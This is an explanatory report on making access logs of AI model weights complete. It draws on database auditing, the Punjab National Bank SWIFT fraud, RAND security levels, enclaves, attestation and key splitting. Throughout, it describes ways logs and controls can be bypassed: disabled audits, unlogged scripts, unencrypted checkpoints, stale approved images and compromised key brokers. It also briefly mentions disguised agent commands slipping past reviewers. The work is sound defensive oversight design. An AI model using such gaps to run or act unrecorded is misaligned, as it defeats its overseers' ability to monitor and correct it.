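Outsiders have had little chance to verify Anthropic's account so far. The public version of its report leaves out one incident entirely, and it omits the specific weaknesses of Anthropic's monitoring because future models might learn about them from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the report for METR, but they worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote,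 though METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. METR has much wider access for its separate investigation of the four break-ins, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

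## What database administrators show about logs kept by the application

Companies had this problem with databases long before they had it with AI models. Suppose a clerk raises someone's salary in the company's payroll application. The application checks that the clerk is allowed to do this, writes a log entry and sends a command to the database engine, the program that stores the data and answers queries. The engine then changes the salary. A database administrator, who keeps the engine running, can connect to it directly and type the same command. The salary changes in the same way, but the application's log has no entry because the command never went through the application.

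Administrators need this access to repair damaged records and restore backups, so a company can't simply take it away. Database vendors and standards bodies have developed several ways to record or limit what administrators do.

### Logging the administrator

The most direct remedy is to write the log inside the database engine, since every command ends up there. Oracle (2020) explains in its database auditing guide that such a log covers commands that arrive over the network, logins on the database machine itself, and stored procedures (small programs kept inside the database). The log may not identify the person behind a command, because many applications use one account for all their users. Oracle lets the application add details to the log entry.

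The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires businesses that handle payment cards to keep records of this kind. Its logging rules, reprinted in WithPCI's *Audit logs are enabled and active for all system components*, cover each person's access to cardholder data and everything done by anyone with administrative access. They explicitly include a person's use of an account meant for an application.

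Engine-level auditing still has gaps, some of them deliberate. Oracle advises customers to choose what they audit, because unnecessary records slow the database down and make malicious activity harder to spot. One sample policy in its guide logs everything done to a table of employees by anyone except one trusted user. Another gap comes from the default settings. Oracle says in its advice on monitoring privileged users that the engine automatically records administrators' commands only until the database opens for use, after which the customer has to set up the auditing.

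pgAudit's *Caveats* warns that this auditing add-on for PostgreSQL, a free database, can't reliably audit superusers, the accounts with unlimited rights. The add-on also isn't guaranteed to log every completed change. If the disk that holds the log fills up, for example, the database can go on making changes while the entries are lost.

Superusers are hard to audit because they can turn the auditing off. In *pgaudit*, a 2014 discussion among PostgreSQL developers, Lane quotes one colleague who wished there were a way to prevent this but didn't think there was. Another replied that the log should at least cover what a superuser did until the auditing was turned off, and that the server should send the entries somewhere the superuser can't destroy them.

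The standard advice now is to send each log record to another system as soon as it's written. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes an option to store audit records on a physically different system, so that someone who takes over the database doesn't also control the log. Oracle's database engine can write the main fields of each entry to a second log that database users can't change, and an auditor can then compare the two logs.

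This protects the integrity of the log, but it doesn't help with entries the engine never wrote. An administrator can switch off auditing, read the salaries and switch it on again. Oracle's database engine always records changes to the audit settings, according to the company's *Provisioning Audit Policies*. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can you provide clarification for logging/audit trail per PCI DSS requirements* explains that the card industry's rules similarly require an entry whenever the log starts, stops or pauses. An auditor would therefore know there was a gap and who made it, but not what happened during it.

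A company can also monitor the network or the machine the database runs on (the host). Oracle sells a product that collects operating system records as well as database commands from network traffic. Such monitoring works even if database administrators turn off the engine's auditing. But a network monitor will miss someone who logs in at the machine itself, and it may be unable to read an encrypted connection. If a user calls a stored procedure, the monitor can record the call but not the commands the procedure runs. Software on the host can catch local logins, though whoever administers the host can usually stop it.

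So it matters who runs the logging. NIST warns that privileged users who are subject to an audit may block it or alter its records, and suggests letting only some of them control the log. A stricter option in the catalogue requires two people to approve any deletion, and NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder. Splitting the roles makes it harder for an administrator to tamper with the log alone, but it doesn't help if the two people work together or if an administrator has a way in that the auditor doesn't know about.

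Someone who copies the database files, or a backup, can get around all of these measures by opening the copy on another machine with auditing switched off. Encryption makes the copy unreadable if a separate team holds the key in a separate system. However, the live engine needs the key, so an administrator who is allowed to query it will still get readable answers, and the company still needs the engine's own log to record those queries.

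### Punjab National Bank

The same gap can exist between two business systems, even when no database administrator is involved. In 2018, Punjab National Bank disclosed that staff at a Mumbai branch had been issuing guarantees that did not appear in the bank's books.

The guarantees were letters of undertaking, in which PNB promises a foreign bank that it will repay an Indian importer's loan if the importer doesn't. The importer needs either an approved credit limit at PNB or a cash deposit of 110% of the amount. After the branch head approves an undertaking, staff send it to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. They also enter it in the core banking system, which records what PNB owes.

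The foreign bank released the money based on the SWIFT message alone, according to witness statements in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (Westminster Magistrates' Court, 2021). The core banking entry was a separate step, so staff could leave it out and the undertaking would still work. Similarly, a model will answer whether or not the gateway has written a log entry.

PNB's investigators found that 1,208 undertakings issued from 2011 to 2017 for the companies of Nirav Modi, a diamond merchant, were missing from the core banking system. New loans repaid old ones, so the foreign banks had little reason to complain. The last 150, issued from February to May 2017 for a total of 65 billion rupees (about $1 billion), were still unpaid when PNB discovered them. PNB should have charged 2.4 billion rupees in commission on them but collected only 78 million.

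The scheme came to light after Gokulnath Shetty, the official who had issued the undertakings, retired in May 2017. On 16 January 2018, Modi's companies asked the branch for about $50 million in new undertakings, and a manager wanted a full cash deposit first. The manager then learned that eight older undertakings for the same companies would fall due on 25 January, and that none of them was in the core banking system. PNB reported those eight to the police on 29 January and had found the other 142 by late February.

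*PNB scam* (2018), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Finance, put the total that PNB had reported at 129.7 billion rupees and dated the first undertakings to March 2011. The fraud therefore lasted nearly seven years before anyone at the bank reported it. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, the total was about $2 billion and included the alleged dealings of Modi's uncle, Mehul Choksi.

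Modi's lawyers told the London court that this was ordinary lending, which the bank's most senior staff knew about, and that PNB had abruptly withdrawn it. The judge found a case to answer, which is not a finding of guilt. *Nirav Modi Extradition After UK Legal Proceedings End* (2026) reports that Modi was still in Britain in July 2026 while legal proceedings over the extradition continued. The missing entries matter for logging even if the defence is right, because a bank can't monitor debts that aren't in its books, however many managers know about them.

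India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2018), disclosed that it had confidentially warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. The ICC reports that Indian police allege PNB officials misled the central bank later in 2016 about how they handled SWIFT. If so, the central bank had relied on a bank's description of its own controls, much as a survey of AI companies relies on their answers.

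After the fraud became public, the central bank made its earlier advice compulsory. It gave banks until 30 April 2018 to link SWIFT fully with their core banking systems, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Sets April 30 Deadline For Linking SWIFT With Core Banking*. Retail Banker International adds that a bank could now issue a loan or guarantee only if the transaction appeared in the core banking system. Staff therefore had to make the entry before they could send the SWIFT message.

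The central bank also wanted different people to operate the two systems, and it wanted an independent check of SWIFT's logs against the core banking entries. That check starts from a record outside the books, as an auditor does when looking for unrecorded sales. If PNB had run this check daily from 2011, it could have caught the first missing undertaking within about a day. PNB has since told its auditors to reconcile all SWIFT messages daily.

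Banks were still slow to comply. The Reserve Bank of India (2019) later assessed 50 major banks and fined 36 of them a total of 710 million rupees for failing to follow its directions on SWIFT. It fined PNB a further 20 million. These banks had a legal order, a deadline and a $2 billion example of what could go wrong. An AI company that has only promised to put all its routes behind a log probably needs at least as much checking.

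### Applying the remedies to model weights

Each of the database remedies has a rough equivalent for a model.

| Remedy for a database | Equivalent for model weights | Use that could still go unlogged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing inside the engine | Logging in the software that runs the model, as well as at the gateway | Runs that use other software, such as a researcher's own script |
| Sending records away at once | Copying each entry to storage that the cluster's administrators can't change | Runs that never produce an entry |
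| Monitoring the network or host | Recording which machines load the weights and how busy their chips are | Runs on machines that nobody monitors; the inputs and outputs of all runs |
| Separating administrator and auditor | Giving control of the log to people who can't start jobs or read the weights | Runs that both groups agree to hide |
| Encryption with keys held elsewhere | Encrypting every checkpoint and releasing the key only to software that logs | Runs on weights that someone has already decrypted |

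Logging requests in the software that runs the model would improve on logging only at the gateway, because it would also record requests that an employee sends straight to a model server over the internal network. It should also add little processor load. In Oracle's tests, writing up to 360,000 audit records an hour, or 100 a second, added a mid-single-digit percentage to the database's processor load. That increase is noticeable because a database query often takes only a few thousandths of a second. A model may spend many seconds of chip time on one request, so an extra log entry would make almost no difference.

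But this kind of logging works less well for models than for databases, because researchers have good reasons to run the weights with other software. A payroll department rarely needs to open its database files with a newly written program, whereas AI researchers routinely run weights with new code.

This makes encryption more important for weights than it is for most databases. It is the only one of the five remedies that can stop a researcher's script from running the model until the script meets the company's conditions, which could include keeping a log. The Reserve Bank's order similarly required a bank to make the entry before it could issue the guarantee. The other four remedies mostly help protect records or detect missing ones.

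### Where the comparison fails

A copied database soon goes out of date. If an administrator copies a bank's customer records in January, the copy won't include February's payments. Anyone who wants current information has to go back to the live system, where the database engine may record each new visit.

A copied model doesn't go out of date in this way. A checkpoint copied in January works as well in December as it did then, even if the company has trained a better model since. One unrecorded copy can therefore allow months of unlogged use without anyone accessing the original again. The record of who read the weights has to go back at least to the oldest checkpoint that would still be useful to somebody.

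A large model, however, is much more expensive to run than a database. An ordinary laptop can search a copied customer list without noticeably changing the electricity bill, but a large model needs several costly accelerators. An auditor can therefore compare the access log with the chip-hours used, a check that would be useless for most databases. Even so, use of a few chips is easy to overlook in a large cluster.

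PNB also had creditors. Each missing undertaking left a foreign bank with a SWIFT message and a date on which it expected its money, so the fraud could last only as long as new loans kept paying off the old ones. When someone secretly runs a model on their employer's chips, nobody outside is waiting to be repaid, so the run could stay hidden indefinitely unless someone at the company looks for it.

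## Restricting who and what can read the weights

A company that wants a complete log can either record a route or remove it. Removing it is often less work, because a removed route needs no logging software or reviewer. The developer in the earlier example, with five stores of weights and six groups of chips, has only seven routes to log once it withdraws the five permissions that no known service uses. If it then merges the five stores into two, the number of possible pairs of store and chip group falls from 30 to 12, so even careless grants of access can't create more than 12 routes.

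AI companies already restrict access to their weights, mainly to prevent theft. Preventing theft also helps keep the access log complete, because a stolen copy runs on someone else's chips, where the developer has no log. But several of the usual controls don't stop an employee from secretly running a model on the company's own chips, because the weights never leave the company.

### RAND's five security levels

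A common yardstick for weight security comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its report on the subject. It defines five levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
- **SL4:** most operations by leading state hacking groups
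- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND thought no company could yet withstand

RAND still uses these levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting research ideas, which are harder to centralise than weights.

RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, starting at SL2. At that level, researchers may still make untracked copies on other servers if the company either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, employees can no longer make a copy on their own. Limiting copies matters for an access log because an inventory of routes to the weights goes out of date whenever someone copies a checkpoint to a new disk.

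SL3 also requires people to use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND suggests three designs, and only one naturally produces a log of use. In that design, users can call only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns tokens. Every call passes through the same software, which can record it.

Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that releases very little data. The remaining option is a sealed room, where engineers work freely on computers with no outside connection and nobody may bring in or remove a storage device. Both make it hard to take the weights away, but someone could still run the model in either place without creating a log entry. RAND argues for the sealed room on the assumption that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper. That holds for two terabytes of weights but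 not for all model output, since a plan for seizing power might fit on a few sheets.

RAND would let at most 100 people use the server with limited output and at most 50 use the sealed room, and would let 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Even under RAND's limits, up to 150 people could run a model unlogged unless the company also logged use inside those two environments.

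SL4 goes further by requiring all connections to the protected machines to pass through simple, specialised hardware that accepts only requests for inference and, if necessary, training, so a researcher's own script could no longer load the weights. Hardware of this general kind was still a goal in 2026, when experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among projects for the field.

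### What each control does for completeness

The table separates the two jobs that access controls can do.

| Control | Effect on a copy leaving the company | Effect on an unlogged run inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Fewer people and programs can take a copy | Fewer people and programs can start a run |
| Approval by two people | A thief must also persuade or deceive a colleague | A colleague knows about the access, but not about each use |
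| List of permitted programs on staff laptops | Blocks malware that might steal credentials | None, because the model runs on the cluster |
| List of permitted programs on the cluster | Blocks unapproved copying tools | Blocks unapproved ways of running the model |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Closes most network exits | None |
| Limit on outbound bandwidth | Makes copying slow and easier to notice | None |
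| Limits on where weights may be stored | Keeps copies off outside storage | Helps only if the limits also apply within the company |
| Identity checks between internal services | Makes it harder for an intruder to move between systems | Can block direct requests to a model server |

A researcher with standing access can read the weights at any time without requesting permission. If 200 researchers have standing access, they could load a model during a combined 33,600 person-hours a week. If each researcher instead requests access for four hours a week, the total falls to 800 person-hours, each covered by a request. However, the company also has to stop the job when the access expires, or the loaded model will keep running.

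Automated accounts are harder to restrict. A nightly evaluation job has to read new checkpoints while its owners are asleep, and anyone who can edit the job's code can use its access. RAND therefore treats code that can access the weights as sensitive and recommends that at least two people approve every change to it.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, which gives an auditor a record from outside the gateway. If someone received access to a checkpoint on Tuesday and the log shows no use of it that week, the auditor can ask what the access was for. But a single approval may cover thousands of prompts, and people who approve routine requests all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic found that staff reviewing its coding agent's commands grew less cautious because almost all of the commands were harmless. Even simple attempts to disguise a bad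 command seemed likely to work.

Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, but that doesn't stop a script on a research cluster. At SL4, RAND would extend the restriction to every device with access to the weights, but it warns that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so many other programs. Most AI research also uses Python, and a company that approves the program that runs Python has in effect approved every Python script, unless it also checks the scripts. Encrypting the weights would restrict such scripts more firmly.

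Storage rules have a similar limit. Anthropic uses technical controls to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, but this restriction still allows a second copy on a research disk inside the perimeter. To detect people looking for copies, RAND suggests leaving a fake set of weights on a server no employee has access to and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. Many of its experts doubted that such decoys work. A decoy also can't expose a researcher who already has access to the real weights.

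Some of Anthropic's less prominent changes in 2026 may do more to make the access log complete. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. If the company applies this to its model servers and has them accept requests only from the gateway, it closes the direct route over the internal network. Anthropic also retired some old configurations and shared internal services, which are easy to leave out of an inventory.

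### How long two terabytes take to leave

A bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can leave a protected environment. Copying the weights out takes their size divided by the permitted rate. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, so copying it out at one gigabit per second would take 16,000 seconds. A thief might take a compressed copy with four bits per weight, which is a quarter of the size and often works nearly as well.

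| Permitted outbound rate | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second, a fast data-centre link | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 5% of the full size per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1% of the full size per year | 100 years | 25 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 570 years | 140 years |

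The three slowest rates come from RAND's examples. For the SL3 server on which researchers can run any code, RAND proposes a limit of 1% of the weights a year, or 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, hardware would limit the combined rate across all of a protected site's connections to about 5% a year. RAND recommends a wide margin because a thief could use a compressed or partial copy.

The limit also has to apply to everyone's combined output. RAND mentions a possible allowance of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the four-bit copy, but 50 working together could do it in ten months.

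Experts argued heatedly about these limits, and some thought they would badly disrupt legitimate work. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 68 million tokens a day at four bytes a token. The eight-chip server described earlier could produce 43 million tokens a day alone, so a large data centre that serves customers would reach the limit almost at once.

None of these rates affects a run on the developer's own chips. The weights travel from the company's storage to its machines over its internal network, so they never cross the boundary where the limit applies. Only the answers might cross it, and even 400 kilobytes an hour is enough for about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, so the limit would not hinder an insider who wanted advice on a secret plan.

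### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits and two-person authorisation in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, to guard its more capable models' weights against non-state attackers. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in how it treats insiders. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, including people with authorised access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes "unsophisticated insiders" in the scope of ASL-3 but explicitly excludes sophisticated ones.

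Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it would cover the researcher who loaded a checkpoint to summarise a contract, along with most of the people who could easily run a model without the gateway. The company said that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

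According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report still placed sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that no frontier developer met the higher standard. The report listed ten security controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known exceptions.

Other developers' positions are harder to establish because, as Lisa Thiergart noted in an undated talk, *Security*, companies don't publicly state which RAND level they have reached. Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that is right, many of them have only recently begun to work on insider threats, since RAND left insiders out of SL2.

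Anthropic's candour is useful to an assessor because it shows that secure weights don't guarantee a complete log. A security programme may exclude the people most able to use the weights unlogged, and even one that includes them might protect only against theft.

### Exceptions for executives and security staff

Access controls also depend on the people who run them. A chief executive can tell the security team to waive a rule, and a security engineer who manages permissions may be able to grant themselves access. RAND's list of ways to obtain weights includes access that some or all of a company's leaders have approved.

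One answer is to make an exception at least as hard to get as the access itself. RAND's SL3 requires several people to approve each new full copy of the weights. They must include a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer, but the executive can't approve a copy alone. The company must also fix the number of copies in advance and record each one.

The same rule has to cover changes to the permission system, or a security engineer could edit the list of approvers. RAND counts configuration files that affect security as sensitive, and at SL3 it wants no "force" option letting one person skip the second approval for sensitive code changes. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours. RAND intended this to stop an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers overnight, but the delay would also give colleagues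 a day to object to a change an executive had ordered.

Several signatures offer little protection if all the signers report to the person who wants the exception. At least one should come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an independent director. This wouldn't stop a group that included every signer, but plotters would have to recruit or deceive someone outside their own chain of command.

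Emergencies need a faster procedure. If a model server fails overnight, an engineer may need access before a director can approve it. The company can grant access immediately, alert several people automatically, end the access after a few hours and require the missing signatures the next day. The request form should treat permission to read the weights and permission to skip the log as separate exceptions, since an engineer repairing a server rarely needs to skip the log.

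An assessor can ask for every exception from the past year, with its reason, signers and end date. At a large developer, an empty list would probably mean that people were making exceptions without recording them, because server failures and impatient executives make some exceptions likely.

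## Releasing the decryption key only to software that logs

Tighter permissions reduce the number of people who can read the weights, but anyone who still has access can load them into a script that keeps no log. A developer can prevent this by encrypting every stored copy of the weights and giving the decryption key only to software that records what it does.

### Encrypted weights and enclaves

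Encryption scrambles a file with a key, typically a random number of 256 bits. Without the key, the file looks like random data, and there are far too many possible keys to try them all. Encrypting the two terabytes of the trillion-weight model therefore makes them useless to anyone who lacks the key. The researcher who loaded a checkpoint to summarise a contract could still copy the file, but the script could not run the model without the key.

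In practice, chips need a model's decrypted weights to compute an answer. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, but they aren't yet practical for AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs. Some machine therefore has to hold the decrypted weights in memory, where its administrator could normally read them.

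An enclave is an isolated environment, enforced by the hardware, meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks the operating system and debugging tools from reading it. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer ones can hold a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, so developers can move existing programs into them.

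Most of a model's computation happens on accelerators, so the protection has to extend to them. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, have enclave features. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in private memory and disable debugging while they work. A developer can also attach an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't fully secure. They also leave the links between accelerators out of scope, although a trillion-weight model needs about eight accelerators working together.

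### Measurement and attestation

An enclave hides a program equally well whether or not the program keeps a log, so whoever holds the decryption key needs to know which program is inside before releasing the key.

The program arrives as a software image, a single package containing the operating system, the model server and everything else the machine will run. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of this software, called its measurement. If someone deletes the line of code that writes log entries, the measurement changes.

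The hardware then signs the measurement, and the signed statement is an attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hardware signs with a private key that software can't read. The nonce is a random number that the checker has just chosen. The checker confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the hash matches an approved image and that the nonce is the one it chose. Without the nonce, an administrator could save a valid attestation on Monday and present it on Tuesday for a machine running different software.

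### The protocol

Before a checkpoint's first run, the developer encrypts it, gives the key to a key broker and destroys the unencrypted copy. The broker is a service that releases the key only when certain conditions hold. Each time a machine loads the weights, the following happens:

1. The machine starts a software image, and the hardware measures it.
2. The image asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a nonce.
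3. The image creates a temporary pair of keys inside the enclave, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the signature, finds the measurement on its list of approved images and confirms that the access log is accepting entries. It then writes an entry with the machine, the image, the checkpoint, the time and the account that asked.
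5. The broker encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only that enclave can read the message.
6. The image decrypts the weights in protected memory.
7. For each request, the image sends an entry to the log and holds back the output until it receives a signed receipt.

Releasing the key in exchange for attestation follows a design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, who also recommend recording every use of the key service to decrypt weights. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes nearly the same sequence for its own hardware. The log check in step 4 and all of step 7 adapt the design to an access log.

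In step 7, the image logs before it answers because otherwise someone could read the answer and cut the power before the entry left the machine. With this order, a crash can at worst leave an entry for an unanswered request. Models usually send their answers a few words at a time, so the image should log the input before it sends the first word and add the output in instalments.

The operator of the machine controls the network and could direct the enclave to a fake log that issues receipts but discards the entries. To prevent this, the image contains the real log's public key and accepts only receipts signed with the matching private key. Replacing the public key would change the image's measurement.

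Entries could still disappear after they reach the log. If each image numbers its entries and records the number of its key release in the first one, an auditor can take the broker's list of releases and ask for an unbroken series of entries for each. If images also write an entry every few minutes, even when idle, the auditor can easily spot a machine whose entries have stopped.

Each step relies on somebody's honesty or competence, as the table shows.

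| Step | What it guarantees | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the checkpoint | A copied file can't run without the key | Staff who handle the weights before encryption and delete the originals |
| Measuring and signing | The broker can tell which image started, and that the hardware is genuine | The chip maker, which controls the signing keys |
| Comparing the image with the approved list | Only software that logs can get the key | Whoever reviews images and edits the list |
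| Recording and releasing the key | Every load of the encrypted weights has an entry | The broker's administrators |
| Logging before output | Every answer has an entry | The image's programmers, and whoever stores the log |

The unencrypted originals may be the hardest to deal with. If a model finishes training outside an enclave, its weights are unencrypted on the training machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training inside an enclave, though their paper doesn't attempt to design a system for doing that. Any copy made before encryption can run without the broker for as long as it exists. Since a new model spends its first weeks on the training cluster, a company that encrypts only at release would leave the weights unencrypted during the period when secret use is most worrying.

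Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other threats the design doesn't protect against, including a malicious image, a compromised administrator of the key service and physical attacks on the hardware.

### One entry per key release, job or request

Take the eight-chip server described earlier, which can complete about 4,300 agent tasks a day, and suppose it runs for 30 days.

| One entry for each | Entries in 30 days | What an investigator would learn |
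|---|---|---|
| Key release | 1 | Who loaded which checkpoint, where and when |
| Four-hour job, with a new key release each time | 180 | The same, and the stated purpose of each job |
| Request | 129,000 | What each task asked for and what the model answered |

Logging one entry per key release is the easiest to enforce, because the broker writes the entry without relying on the image. But a single entry would then cover 129,000 tasks. One entry per job is better, provided the image erases the weights when the job ends. It is safer to end a job after a fixed number of tokens than after a fixed number of hours, because the operator may be able to interfere with the machine's clock.

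Only an entry per request shows what someone did with the model. These entries depend on the image's code, and a bug could make the image skip some requests without anyone noticing. A company should also keep the broker's entries so that the two records can be compared. For reinforcement learning, one entry can reasonably point to a stored file of transcripts instead.

The image can encrypt the content of each log entry so that only reviewers can decrypt it. The account, time and checkpoint remain readable for routine checks, but nobody can read the prompt until a reviewer with authority decrypts it. This should make the log more acceptable to staff and to customers who care about privacy.

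### When the log is down

If the log stops accepting entries, the image has to either stop answering or keep answering without a complete log. A log that works 99.9% of the time is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Few companies would want customers to lose service for that long because of a logging fault.

If the model keeps running when the log is unreachable, an insider who can block the network connection to the log could use the model unrecorded for as long as the block lasts. Saving entries on the machine's own disk until the log recovers doesn't solve this, because the operator can wipe the disk.

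A better answer is to make outages rare. Suppose the company runs three copies of the log in different places and the image needs receipts from any two. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, at least two are down about 0.0003% of the time, or eight seconds a month. Real failures are less independent, since one faulty update can take down all three copies, but the improvement would still be large.

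A company could also set different rules for different models. During a logging outage, a public model with its usual safeguards could keep running, because a few unlogged minutes give an insider little that a paying customer doesn't have. For unreleased models and helpful-only versions, the image should stop. Some research would halt, but that is a much smaller loss than cutting off customers.

### Who approves the images

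In practice, "software that logs" means any image on the broker's approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one party builds the image alone, the others can't be sure it matches the source code they reviewed. They prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. An outside auditor can then read the code, build the image and check that its measurement matches the one on the list.

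Reading the code of an entire model server is a lot of work, and engineers are likely to change that code often to make the server faster. One way to reduce the work is to give the enclave a single exit and put a small logging program in front of it. Engineers can then change the model server often, because its outputs still have to pass through the logging program, which rarely changes. This is close to Anderson's 1972 requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test in full. The design works only if the model server can't tamper with the logging program or send outputs by another route, so reviewers would have to check the barrier between the two programs as well.

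An image that lets users run their own scripts is unsuitable, because the measurement covers only the software loaded at startup. Debug mode creates a similar problem by letting an outsider watch or alter a running enclave, so the broker must reject any attestation that shows debug mode is on.

The list of images that can receive the key also has to be kept up to date. Suppose the company discovers that version 12 of its image fails to log requests that contain pictures, and moves every machine to version 13. If version 12 stays on the list, an insider can start it again and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this kind of attack and advise removing a flawed image's access to the key straight away.

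Whoever can edit the list can in effect release the key. In many companies this would be a cloud administrator, because the most convenient broker is the key service the cloud provider already offers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over such an account could gain access to the weights with a simple policy edit. A broker on the developer's own hardware avoids that weakness but is harder to build well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider running the broker inside an enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere a person could read it. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this.

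For especially risky models, the broker can stay offline until somebody has a reason to load the weights. This would suit archived checkpoints, which people rarely need. Each checkpoint should also have its own key, so that permission to load one doesn't give access to the rest.

### Splitting the key

A developer can divide the key so that no single officer can release it. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. It gives one officer the point (1, 8), another (2, 11) and another (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, which is the value of *y* where *x* = 0. One officer alone can't, because a line through a single point can have any value there. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which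 a single officer's point reveals nothing about the secret. To require three officers out of five, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

Whoever combines the officers' shares has the whole key, so it is safer to combine them inside the enclave. Each officer runs a separate broker that holds one share, checks the attestation independently and encrypts its share so that only the enclave can read it. The full key then exists only in protected memory.

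This arrangement also makes the record of key releases more reliable. With a three-of-five split, at least three brokers log every release, so hiding a release would mean altering at least three logs controlled by different people. Two brokers can also fail without stopping work. As with signatures on an exception, the protection disappears if all the officers report to the same executive, so an independent director and an outside auditor should hold shares of the key. Three officers could still conspire to rebuild the key on an ordinary machine and run the model without any log.

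### Ledgers of models and requests

The broker also needs a reliable list of existing checkpoints. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest a way to keep one. They mainly address how to catch a thief who smuggles weights out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's answers. They propose rerunning a random sample of logged requests, which works only if the log is complete and unaltered. They discuss how to ensure this in an appendix.

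The proposal uses two ledgers, each a hash tree. Software builds the tree by hashing every record, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash remains at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash. Proving that a record belongs to the tree takes one extra hash per level, so a proof needs about 20 hashes for a ledger of a million requests and 12 for a ledger of 2,160 hourly checkpoints.

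The model ledger has an entry for each checkpoint, and the inference ledger has one for each record of a request and its answer. Whenever the server loads a model, an input or an output into memory, it hashes the data and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. A trusted logging device signs the hashes with a key that exists nowhere else. Other systems that refer to ledger entries keep their own copies of the hashes and occasionally check that the ledger still contains them, so an attacker would have to break into many systems to remove an entry.

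A model ledger would help with the forgotten checkpoints that an inventory tends to miss, because a server that follows the rule won't load unregistered weights. But the server performs this check on itself, and Rinberg and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that an attacker may control the inference server. Such an attacker could skip the check. Encryption would fix this if the check is part of the approved image and the broker gives the key only to that image, because a server that skips the check would then never get readable weights. Rinberg and colleagues sketched the ledgers in a few paragraphs but did not build or test them.

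### Systems that use attestation to hide data

Companies already run much of this machinery, mostly to assure customers that nobody can read their data. The best-documented example is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of each software release in a public log that it can't alter unnoticed. Before a phone sends a request, it checks that the server's attested measurement is in that log, then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. The servers delete the data after answering. They have no remote shell for administrators to type commands into, and no general-purpose logging.

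Apple therefore uses attestation to show that its servers don't keep a record of what people ask. But attestation establishes only which software is running, so it can also be used to show that a server runs software that logs requests. For an access log, the key broker withholds the key to the weights from any server running unlisted software, just as the phone withholds a request in Apple's system. Publishing the measurements would also let outsiders confirm that the company hadn't quietly approved an image that skips the log.

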